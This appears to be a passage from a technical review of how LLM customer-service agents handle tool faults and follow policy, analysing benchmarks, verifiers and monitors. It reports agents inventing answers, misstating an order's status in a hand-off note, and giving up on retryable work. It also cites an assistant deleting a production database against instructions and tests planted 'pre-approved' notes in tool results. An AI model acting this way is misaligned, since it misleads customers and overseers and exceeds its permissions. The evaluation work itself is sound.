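*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) combined faults with rewording and compared two scaffolds under both. The benchmark has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The program then checks that the cheaper of two flights has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name.

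Each task came in three wordings. Light rewording used synonyms, different date formats and a different order of requirements. Medium rewording added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections. The corrections were part of the task description, so the agent read them before it acted. Mei's change of mind would be harder to handle, because it could come after the agent had already made a write.

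The tools either worked normally or failed on 17.5% of calls through timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, changed formats and stale data. Each agent ran every task twice in each of the six combinations of wording and faults, for a total of 240 runs per agent and model.

One agent was ReAct, and the other, labelled Reflexion, was ReAct with reflection after failures. It made a few more tool calls after each fault, which suggests that it continued from where it was instead of starting over. That would make it closer to reflection after an error than to retry reflection. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o but compared the scaffolds only with Gemini:

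| Measure | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, original wording | 97.5% (78 of 80) | 96.3% (77 of 80) |
| Passed, medium rewording | 90.0% (72 of 80) | 86.3% (69 of 80) |
| Recovered from a fault | 80.9% (38 of 47) | 67.3% (35 of 52) |
| Extra tool calls per fault | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Gupta concludes that simpler agents hold up better under stress. The pass rates are weak evidence for this, because the gaps between agents are only one run and three runs. The rough 95% range for the three-run gap is −6 to +14 percentage points. For a gap of that size, the range would exclude zero only with about 570 runs per agent, seven times as many as Gupta had.

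The recovery gap is larger, at 13.5 points, but it is based on only 99 faults. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z of about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +31 points. ReAct did better on both measures, so the claim may be right, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

Other conclusions in the paper have the same problem. Gupta names rate limits as the most damaging fault because agents passed 93.75% of runs with rate limits alone and 96.25% with the usual mixture. With 80 runs of each, that is 75 passes against 77.

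Both agents also used function calling with JSON arguments, so the study compares reflection with no reflection. Its labels can be misread as showing that ReAct beats function calling under faults, but it did not test text ReAct against native function calling.

### Why reflection could make faults worse

The evidence is thin, but the result is plausible. When a tool times out, the best response is often to repeat the call. Prompting the model to explain what it did wrong implies that it made a mistake, so it may abandon a good plan for a worse one.

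Reflection can also lead to more calls, and each call can run into another fault. By the counts above, Reflexion made about 94 extra calls after faults and ReAct about 56. At a fault rate of 17.5%, the 38 additional calls would run into six or seven more faults, about half of them timeouts or rate limits. This could explain most of the difference between 52 and 47, though chance could explain it too.

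A larger experiment, *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026), shows how advice after a fault can backfire. Agents used GitLab, a server for managing software projects, to read files, create one issue and write a report. In one group, agents that tried to finish with steps missing received a neutral message to "take one more ordinary turn". In the other, they received a list of the unfinished steps, retry instructions and the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

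With GPT-4o mini, the neutral group succeeded in 142 of 216 runs and the advised group in 124. In 20 matched pairs only the neutral run succeeded, and in two only the advised run did. All 20 involved rate limits that lasted one or five seconds. In each, the agent received the advice and still had its tools, but called none of them and reported that a rate limit had stopped it. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, advice made no clear difference. With the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, only the neutral run succeeded in 17 pairs, all during bursts of server errors, and there were no pairs in which only the advised run succeeded.

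Advice helped when it was revised to also tell the agent which of its operations had gone through. With this version, the agent reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. The added information about the environment helped the agent more than encouragement to think did.

A few lines of code can handle brief faults. In an earlier experiment by Gupta, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 21 of 48 rate-limited runs without help. A single automatic retry raised this to 46, and so did an extra model turn. The retry avoids an extra model call, in which the model could misinterpret the error.

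Iannillo and colleagues compared three complete agent programs under the fault mixture from their failure reports. One plans several calls in each round, and the other two run ReAct-style loops from LangChain and OpenAI. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. After a failure, the planner usually switched tools, while the ReAct-style agents gave up more often than they retried.

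LangChain's agent lost the least, but its lead over the planner was barely significant and its lead over OpenAI's agent was not significant. The planner met 8.6 faults per run and the others about two, which may explain the planner's losses. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's agent did almost as badly, since that agent met the fewest faults. A language model scored these runs, and it gave one agent 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task even though the agent had converted units from memory without using the tools. Checking the final state would be more reliable.

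Models can also be trained to recover from errors. *ReGRPO* (2026) starts from a correct step, changes the tool or an argument so that the call fails, and trains the model on the error, a written reflection and the corrected call. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that an earlier project, PALADIN, raised recovery from 23.75% to 89.86% by injecting execution errors into training runs. Dong and colleagues also trained on injected failures. These results don't contradict ReliabilityBench, because a trained model has seen which response works for each error, while a prompted one has to guess from a single message.

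### Going back after other work has finished

Some failures become apparent only after later steps have used the result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that searches three calendars for a free time, sends invitations, and then discovers that the search used old data. The program can easily restore the state from before the search and search again, but the invitations already name a time that the new search may rule out.

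Their system, DART, allows a partial rollback only after four steps:

1. It identifies exactly which step failed, including which occurrence if the step ran more than once.
2. It finds a point from which that step can restart without reopening unrelated work.
3. It looks for a saved checkpoint at such a point.
4. It rejects the checkpoint if a later, completed step used the failed step's output, or if the rollback would cross an action that the builder has marked as irreversible.

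If any step fails, DART blocks the rollback and reruns the whole task. It recovered every test case in which later work depended on the failed step, while going back to the start of that step failed. But builders have to define the restart points by hand.

A shop can't use the fallback, because rerunning Mei's conversation wouldn't undo her return. The shop can still use the fourth step as a rule in its own scaffold. When an agent tries to redo something, code checks whether any completed write depends on it, and a human takes over if one does.

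### Errors that look like data

DART reacts to failures that produce a signal, such as an exception or a timeout. *Tools Fail* (2024) studied tools that return wrong results without any error, including a broken calculator. Models tended to accept the wrong results, though a warning in the prompt helped them detect mistakes. *RITE* (2026) covers the same problem in online shopping, where a tool might return a nearly identical product, a shifted number or an outdated record.

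Kraishan measured the difference in longer tasks. Six models worked through 24 tasks with native function calling, and a wrapper injected one fault per run. Another model, which didn't know whether there had been a fault, read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem:

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
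| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference to the two Claude models that received it. The warnings in *Tools Fail* may have worked because the models in that paper judged one result at a time, while Kraishan's agents also had to continue a task.

Final-state scoring can miss these errors, because an agent that reads a false price and repeats it to the customer leaves the database unchanged. Kraishan compared each faulty run with a clean run of the same task, and 60.4% of the runs with a wrong value ended in the same state. Two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so by this measure the wrong values appeared almost harmless. Tests therefore also have to check the agent's messages, as τ-bench does for the facts its answer key requires.

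Kaynar and colleagues checked the answers. They gave four ReAct-style agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and sorted each faulty run by its final answer:

| Fault | Correct | Made-up answer | Admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

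In one run, a file lookup returned half the rows, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750. The agent had no reason to retry because the call appeared to have worked.

They also ran the agents without written reasoning, which is the closest these studies come to testing ReAct's thoughts under faults. The share of correct answers was almost the same with reasoning (45.6%) and without it (45.5%). But removing the reasoning raised the share of made-up answers from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. Measuring only the success rate would have missed this change in how the agents failed.

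Kraishan's results seem to show the opposite. Models with a reasoning mode treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often than related models without one, though they changed their next action more often. They may have noticed some faults in their hidden reasoning and adjusted without mentioning it, which Kraishan's measure counts as not noticing. However, they did not recover more often.

An honesty instruction reduced made-up answers overall but not on partial data, where the agent had no indication that anything was missing. Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a monitor. A stronger model looks for errors and can redirect the agent, and ordinary code checks the final answer. The code rejects an answer if none of its main figures appears in any tool result, and it recalculates simple totals. Correct answers rose to 56.3% and made-up ones fell to 10.8%. An early version used a model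 to judge whether answers were made up. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, because when a tool returns only half the rows, their sum still follows from what it returned. A shop can catch some of these cases before the model sees them. If an order record includes the total paid, code can check that the listed items add up to it, and a lookup that left out Mei's chair would fail that check.

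### Tools that change for good

Kraishan also tested a renamed parameter and a tool that disappeared. Agents noticed each fault about 91% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Runs with the renamed parameter took almost two extra steps on average. The rename was easier to handle than a real one, because the error appeared once and later calls worked normally.

A permanent rename could be worse for native function calling than for text actions, because strict schemas restrict the model to the field names in its tool definition. If the shop renames `item_ids` and nobody updates the definition, the agent will keep sending the old name even if the error message gives the new one. A text agent could copy the new name from the error. These studies didn't test this, but it is easy to try. Generating tool definitions from the code that runs the tools fixes the problem.

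An agent can also learn a changed system before it serves anyone. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 explore unfamiliar websites by pursuing ten invented goals on each, such as searching for a flight without choosing a date. After each action, the program recorded what happened, for example that the "Go" button opens a calendar. Another model deleted the obvious entries, and the rest went into the agent's prompt. Success on 48 tasks that each spanned several websites rose from 2% to 23%. An agent that explores this way will place orders and change records, so it needs a copy of the system to explore.

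### Environments that don't wait

All these tests pause the world while the model generates its response. Gaia2, by Froger and colleagues, simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, and its clock keeps running while the model writes, so messages can arrive before it finishes. One task is to ask some colleagues who is ordering the cab and to order one if nobody has replied after three minutes. The agent must act at most 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. The program checks every change the agent makes, not only the final state, so it also catches an agent that books the wrong thing and then corrects it.

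GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but completed none of the timed tasks. When its thinking took no simulated time, it completed 34.4% of them. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on these tasks from 8.1% to 26.7%.

The standard scaffold was text ReAct with one tool call per step. Froger and colleagues also tried a scaffold that can make several calls at once:

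| Model | Long tasks, ReAct | Long tasks, parallel calls | Timed tasks, ReAct | Timed tasks, parallel calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 59.7% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 31.9% | 34.9% | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 52.7% | 51.7% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

Only Llama's drop on the long tasks is clearly larger than the margin of error. Parallel calls saved GPT-5 at low effort an average of 435 seconds on the long tasks but did not improve its results on the timed ones. The scaffold therefore mattered much less than the model's speed.

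Newer work tries to teach models how long to think. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) uses environments that move on at fixed intervals and apply a default action if the agent hasn't chosen one. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) addresses reasoning while the environment changes. Another approach splits the agent in two. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), one process plans continuously, and a faster one acts at the end of each interval, using whatever part of the plan is ready.

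A text chat rarely has deadlines of a few seconds, but customers can send messages while the model is thinking. Gaia2's scaffold adds new messages to the context before each model call, which would be too early in a shop. If Mei writes "wait, exchange them instead" while the model is composing the call that returns her bottle, the scaffold will add her message to the context only after the return has gone through. A shop's scaffold should check for new messages immediately before every write and hold the call if there is one.

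## Keeping the agent within its rules

In most failed runs on τ-bench, the tools work, but the agent changes the wrong thing, breaks a rule in its written policy or stops too early. Reading the logs is the quickest way to find out which of these happened and whether another scaffold could have helped.

### What the failed runs look like

Yao and colleagues took one run of each of the 115 retail tasks by their GPT-4o function-calling agent. Forty runs failed. Four of those failures came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's script, and the researchers sorted the other 36 by hand:

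| Failure | Share | Runs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument in a call, or wrong information to the customer | 55% | 20 |
| Wrong decision | 25% | 9 |
| Request only partly done | 19% | 7 |

They print a full log of each kind. The first is of the exchange for the wrong lamp. Mei Kovacs asked for a dimmer lamp, and the agent offered her two as matches, but one was exactly as bright as the lamp she had. She chose that one, and the exchange went through without an error. The only sign of the mistake is that the new lamp's description contradicts her request a few messages earlier.

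The wrong decision, which is easier to spot, was to exchange one of two items too early. When Yusuf Rossi then asked to exchange the other, the shop refused because the order's status was no longer "delivered". The agent transferred him to a human and wrote in a note that the order was still "delivered", although the result of the first exchange had shown the new status.

A partly completed request is the hardest failure to spot in the log. In one case, Mei Patel had mistyped her address, and the agent looked up both of her orders and found the wrong house number on each. It corrected her profile and one order but not the other. Every call in the log is correct, but the call to update the second order is missing. Patel was partly to blame, because she asked only about "the order address". Yao and colleagues found that tasks with more write actions were harder.

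In the lamp log, the agent followed the rule that it broke with Yusuf Rossi. It warned Mei Kovacs, without being asked, that an order allows only one return or exchange. The model, policy and tool descriptions were the same in both conversations, so the agent also had the rule when it broke it.

Mishra and colleagues read GPT-4o's function-calling and ReAct runs, up to five per task, and sorted the errors by cause. In "user instruction hallucination", the simulated customer departs from the script. "Agent hallucination" covers incomplete or incorrect answers to a request, such as leaving out an item or changing the wrong order. In a "domain policy violation", the agent breaks a written rule. In "contextual misinterpretation", the agent misreads the request, such as by processing a return when a customer asks to return an item and get a different one, which is an exchange.

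Labels like these can mark the wrong step. In Mei Davis's conversation, Mishra and colleagues label the attempted exchange as the policy violation, but the shop's code blocked that call. The mistake that mattered was the agent's earlier statement that she could return the bottle and exchange the other two items. A builder who fixed only the labelled step would add a status check to a tool that already has one.

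The next table lists what to look for in a log and whether the scaffold could be to blame:

| Failure | Sign in the log | Could the scaffold be at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves the script | Messages contradict the script | Rarely, but more questions give the simulator more chances to slip |
| Wrong argument | A real ID that doesn't fit the request | Partly, if tools return long lists for the model to search |
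| Wrong information | A figure that matches no tool result | Partly, if nothing checks messages |
| Wrong decision or broken rule | A status error straight after a successful write, or a write without a "yes" | Yes, if nothing reviews writes |
| Misread request | A return where the customer described an exchange | Partly, if the agent never restates the request |
| Part-done request | A request with no matching call | Yes, if nothing keeps a list of requests |

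Mishra and colleagues pooled the ReAct and function-calling runs and described the types of failure without counting them for each scaffold, so their classification can't show which scaffold causes more of any type. A builder can find out by running both on the same tasks and labelling the failures without knowing which agent produced them.

### Removing the policy

A simple test of whether an agent uses its rules is to delete them and see what changes. Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the system prompt of two function-calling agents and measured pass^1 again:

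| Model and tasks | With policy | Without policy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2% | 56.8% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2% | 10.8% | −22.4 |
| GPT-3.5, retail | 20.0% | 14.5% | −5.5 |
| GPT-3.5, airline | 10.8% | 9.6% | −1.2 |

Without the policy, GPT-4o scored 22.4 points lower on the airline tasks but only 4.4 lower on retail. If each score comes from three runs per task, the retail drop could be chance, while the airline drop has a rough 95% range of 13 to 31 points. GPT-3.5's airline score had little room to fall because the model could hardly do those tasks even with the policy.

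Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's retail successes came mostly from using the tools in a common-sense way. Another explanation is that the retail tools contain some of the same rules as the policy, which they deleted from the system prompt. The exchange tool's description includes the one-exchange limit and an instruction to get an explicit "yes", and its code rejects an order that hasn't been delivered. The airline policy, by contrast, states twice that the API does not check whether a reservation qualifies for a change or a cancellation. The test therefore measures what the policy text adds to the tools, which in retail already contained much of the policy.

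The score also can't show whether an agent stopped asking for confirmation after losing the policy, because the database doesn't record those requests.

Changing a rule is a stricter test than deleting it, because a model can't guess the new rule from common sense. The airline gives gold members three free bags in economy. A tester could cut that to one, correct the answer keys, and see whether the agent now charges $50 for the second bag. Running this test on every candidate scaffold would measure controllability directly. Yao and colleagues ran their deletion test only on function-calling agents, so their results don't show whether ReAct or a pre-execution check makes an agent more responsive to its rules.

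### Is function calling harder to control?

Mishra and colleagues write that function calling "offers limited controllability", even with tailored system prompts. As evidence, they report that GPT-4o's performance fell by 12% when they combined function calling with the FACT (follow-up question acting) prompt.

Under the FACT prompt, the agent may call a tool only when it has valid data for every relevant rule, and it must ask for whatever is missing. If a customer gives a placeholder such as "123456", the agent must ask for the real value. If what the customer says conflicts with the database, the agent must point this out. In the prompt's example, a customer wants a refund for three passengers on a reservation that has two, and the agent asks whether there is another booking.

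The 12% appears in a single sentence, with no table, number of runs or list of tasks, and no indication of whether it is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. If it is a relative drop on the airline tasks alone, it comes to about five points, which could be due to chance with five runs per task.

FACT's text format, which clashes with native calls, could also explain the drop. A model that obeyed the format would have sent its calls to the customer as messages, and the database wouldn't have changed. The model would then have failed because it followed its instructions, which is the opposite of limited controllability.

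The printed prompt also tells the agent to choose only from a list of suggested tools, which another part of the researchers' system supplies. If the researchers used the same prompt without that part, the agent had no list to choose from. More questions would also have given the simulated customer more chances to make mistakes.

The missing experiment is easy to run. It would add FACT's prompt, including its advice about asking but not its output format, to a native function-calling agent. A related test suggests that the advice itself has some value, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Mishra and colleagues put either FACT or a standard ReAct prompt into their full system, changing nothing else. Airline pass^1 was 45.2% with FACT and 40.0% with ReAct, and the system solved 15 tasks in all five runs with FACT and 11 with ReAct.

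The 12% drop is therefore poor evidence about function calling. The policy-removal test shows that a function-calling GPT-4o did respond to its instructions, at least on the airline tasks, but was far from reliable in following them.

### IRMA: repeating the rules at every turn

The system that FACT belongs to is IRMA, the input-reformulation method that made GPT-4o more repeatable but no more accurate than plain function calling. Its premise is that agents forget things in long conversations, so the scaffold should repeat what matters. When the customer sends a message, IRMA does four things:

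1. **Memory.** Ordinary code collects the customer's messages so far and places them in a tagged block.
2. **Rule list.** A model call reads the request and writes a short checklist of the relevant policy rules. If the customer is only answering the agent's question, it returns "None".
3. **Tool list.** Another model call picks the tools that fit the request and explains each choice in one line.
4. **Action.** The agent receives all of this with the new message and decides what to do, following the FACT prompt.

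The help comes before the agent decides, and nothing reviews its call afterwards. In Mei Davis's case, a good rule list would have put the limit of one return or exchange next to her two requests before the agent's first promise. But her last message before the return, "Yes, let's proceed with both exchanges and the return," answered a question from the agent, so the rule list could have come back as "None" just before the write.

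Mishra and colleagues tested every combination of the three added parts on the 50 airline tasks. The last column converts pass^5 into tasks:

| Parts switched on | pass^1 | pass^5 | Tasks solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 41.6% | 0.16 | 8 |
| Rule list | 41.6% | 0.14 | 7 |
| Tool list | 42.4% | 0.10 | 5 |
| Memory and rule list | 42.8% | 0.22 | 11 |
| Memory and tool list | 44.8% | 0.12 | 6 |
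| Rule list and tool list | 38.0% | 0.16 | 8 |
| All three | 45.2% | 0.30 | 15 |

The researchers conclude that the parts complement each other, but the pattern is odd. Each part on its own did worse than plain function calling, which solved ten of these tasks in all five runs. Adding the tool list to memory lowered the count from eight to six, yet adding it to memory and the rule list raised the count from 11 to 15. A four-task lead on 50 tasks has a rough range of −9 to +25 percentage points. The table also has no row for the FACT prompt on its own, so we can't tell from it how much the prompt contributed.

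Later work gives some support to memory and the rule list. Saeidi and colleagues had a model diagnose the failures of four Qwen agents and recommend helpers, and it recommended those two most often. The best memory size was six in retail, where conversations are longer, and two in airline. A builder who wants to try IRMA could start with memory, which needs no extra model call, and then add the rule list.

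### How well newer models follow a policy in the prompt

The system prompt is the only means of control that every scaffold has. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well it works with two scores. Compliance is the share of tasks in which a language model, reading the record, found that the agent broke no rule. For each task with a violation, the model also rated the worst one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0), and the harm score is 1 minus the average of these ratings.

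On all 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the 13 agents had compliance scores between 0.59 and 0.95, and the more accurate agents tended to break fewer rules (correlation 0.92). The most accurate agent, at 58.8%, had the best compliance score, 0.95, but the worst harm score, 0.21, because its few violations were usually serious. With so few cases, that harm score could easily change with more runs. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

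### Correcting the thoughts

ReAct offers a second place to intervene, because a person or program can read a thought before the action runs. *Think Twice Before You Act* describes Thought-Aligner, a small safety model that rewrites unsafe thoughts without changing the agent. The agent receives the corrected thought and then chooses its action.

Correcting the agent's thoughts could have worked in Mei Davis's case if the agent had written "I will return the bottle, then exchange the other two". The scaffold must be able to read and replace the thoughts, which rules out the encrypted reasoning of current Claude models. The method also assumes that the agent acts on its thoughts, but agents in earlier ReAct tests often took invalid actions right after a thought. Correcting thoughts is therefore a useful addition to a check on the function call, but a weak replacement for one.

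### Guarding the write actions

Write actions are the obvious place for a check. Cuadron and colleagues tried to measure how much they matter. For each τ-bench run, they counted how far the number of writes and the number of reads differed from a successful reference run, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the two differences. The result is an odds ratio, the factor by which each additional difference multiplies the odds of success:

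| Model | Retail, per write | Retail, per read | Airline, per write | Airline, per read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

If Claude had a 50% chance of completing an airline task, one extra or missing write action would cut it to about 4%, and one extra or missing read action to about 45%. The paper's abstract swaps the airline and retail domains, so it reports the largest effect for retail.

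Much of this result follows from how τ-bench scores a run. A run passes only if the final database matches the answer key, so a missing or extra write nearly always causes a failure, while an extra lookup can't change the database. The regression also includes only the number of writes, so an exchange for the wrong lamp doesn't count as a deviation, even though wrong arguments and wrong information were the largest group of failures in the logs that Yao and colleagues read.

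Writes make up only 14 to 18% of an agent's steps, so checking all of them is practical. The researchers' safeguard, SABER, has three parts. Before a write, a helper model restates the call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The helper also inserts a short reminder of the rules that apply. Finally, it summarises older parts of the conversation and keeps only those relevant to the customer's latest message.

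The researchers tested the first two parts separately with Qwen3 Thinking on their corrected tasks:

| Tasks | Without SABER | Reminder | Confirmation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Retail | 66.9% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

On the airline tasks, the gains from the two parts add up. On the retail tasks, each part alone gained about 14 points, and combining them gained nothing more. A builder with a retail agent might therefore choose the reminder, because it doesn't interrupt the customer. The gain also depends on which model is the helper. On the airline tasks, Qwen3 Thinking gained about 20 points with a related model, Qwen3 Instruct, as the helper, but only about 10 as its own helper.

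SABER lets the agent's next action run without another check once the customer has replied, which prevents endless confirmation loops. If the customer corrects a detail and the agent then makes a different mistake, nothing stops the new call. (An unrelated 2026 benchmark for coding agents, also called *SABER*, concludes that refusing unsafe requests is not enough, and that agents must also choose operations with the fewest privileges.)

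### A verifier that reads the conversation

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a check on newer models. Each time the agent proposes a write, a second model call receives the proposed write, the policy, a checklist for that tool and the whole conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the write. When it blocks one, it tells the agent in one to three sentences what is missing, such as an offer of insurance that the agent never made. Reads are not checked.

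The researchers compared this verifier with the policy in the system prompt alone and with ToolGuard, which turns the policy into Python checks. ToolGuard's checks can look up records but can't see the conversation. The main test was the airline domain of τ²-bench, where 24 tasks require the agent to refuse a request and 26 require it to act. The table counts the tasks that each agent solved in all four runs:

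| Model | Task type | Prompt only | Python checks | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Refuse (24) | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | Act (26) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refuse (24) | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Act (26) | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Refuse (24) | 18 | 19 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Act (26) | 6 | 3 | 6 |

With the verifier, all three agents refused correctly every time. It barely helped on tasks that required an action, and GPT-5.4 still solved only five of those 26 reliably. Faulty answer keys may explain some of those failures, but a check on writes mainly prevents forbidden actions and doesn't much improve how the agent handles permitted ones. Each model gained 3 to 6 tasks. Statistical tests support the effect for the three models together, though several of the single-model results could be due to chance.

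The verifier gained one task out of 114 in retail and one out of 114 in telecom. A version without the checklist lost six tasks in retail and five in telecom. This fits the policy-removal test, because a check that enforces the policy adds little where the tools already enforce much of it.

A verifier needs the conversation to check an agent's actions against the policy. Kang and colleagues count 43 requirements in the airline policy, 29 of which depend on what the customer and agent said or on earlier lookups. For example, a booking call can be right only if the customer has confirmed it. When the researchers hid the conversation from a verifier, none of the 104 runs that required an action succeeded. The verifier built by Mishra and colleagues is also given only the rules and the planned call, which may help explain why it did no better than plain function calling.

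Asking the agent to review its own call, with the same policy and checklist, was less effective than using a separate verifier. GPT-5.4 solved 23 of the 50 tasks in all four runs without a check, 25 with self-review and 29 with the separate verifier. With a cheaper verifier, GPT-5.4 mini, the agent solved 26, and a run cost about 13% less.

The verifier also helped GPT-5.4 resist some attempts to get around the rules. When a customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the model refused reliably on 18 of the 24 tasks without the verifier and 21 with it. When the researchers planted a "pre-approved" note in the tool results, the model refused reliably on 16 tasks without the verifier and 22 with it.

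The verifier checks only write calls, so it does not check what the agent promises. The agent could still have told Mei Davis that she could have both the return and the exchange. To catch the problem, the verifier would have had to check the return against the conversation and detect that she also wanted an exchange.

### Rules in the tool's own code

Rules written in ordinary code apply every time, whichever scaffold the agent uses. τ-bench's exchange function checks that the order exists and is delivered, that the items belong to it, that each new item is an available variant of the same product, and that a gift card can cover any difference in price. The policy also forbids exchanging an item for an identical one, but the function lacks the one line of code needed to check this, so such an exchange can go through.

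Code can also enforce much of the airline's policy. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, if the airline cancelled the flight, or on a business ticket. Code can check these conditions from the booking time, the flight's status and the cabin. Otherwise the customer needs insurance and a covered reason, such as illness, and the reason appears only in the conversation. A builder could let code check everything except the reason and have a verifier judge that.

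ToolGuard shows the risk of trying to cover too much with code. Its checks blocked 74% of GPT-5.4's write calls, compared with 44% for the verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 no longer reliably solved eight of the 13 action tasks that it had solved reliably without them. Its fixed error messages also led agents to retry blindly, whereas the verifier's message named the missing step. The wording of a refusal matters in a simple shop as well. The agents serving Mei Davis and Yusuf Rossi received the message "Non-delivered order cannot be exchanged" and had to guess the cause. "This order has already had its one return or exchange" would have told them.

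Some checks in code make almost no mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, checked 9,930 shell commands (text instructions to a computer) before running them. The checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of valid ones. Checking the syntax and whether the program exists caught half of all errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the check on a command's options, which relied on incomplete help texts. A builder can block actions that fail a reliable check and only give a warning when an uncertain check fails.

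Althoubi also found that whether mistakes are visible depends on the form of the tool. When agents edited code by line number, a shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that had to quote the text they were replacing failed cleanly. Similarly, if a shop's return tool requires the item's name as well as its ID, a call that pairs the chair's ID with "water bottle" fails instead of returning the chair by mistake.

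### Which control stops which failure

| Means of control | Scaffold | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | Any | Forbidden requests that the model recognises | Rules that the model overlooks in that run |
| Rules and requests repeated each turn | Any | Forgotten requests and some false promises | Wrong IDs |
| Readable thoughts | ReAct with visible thoughts | Bad plans that the model writes down | Calls that don't follow from the thought |
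| Verifier before writes | Self-reflection | Missing confirmations and forbidden writes | Wrong messages and writes that the agent never attempts |
| Customer confirmation | Any | Writes that the customer doesn't want | Writes whose consequences the customer doesn't know |
| Rules in the tool's code | Any | Wrong status, invented IDs and unavailable items, every time | Valid calls for the wrong item |

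Nearly all of these controls miss partly completed requests, because a check on calls can't catch a call the agent never makes. A scaffold can catch some of these omissions by keeping a list of the customer's requests and comparing it with the completed writes before the conversation ends. That would not have helped Mei Patel, who never mentioned her second order. A rule in the address tool would have helped her by listing, after one order was corrected, her other pending orders that still had the old address.
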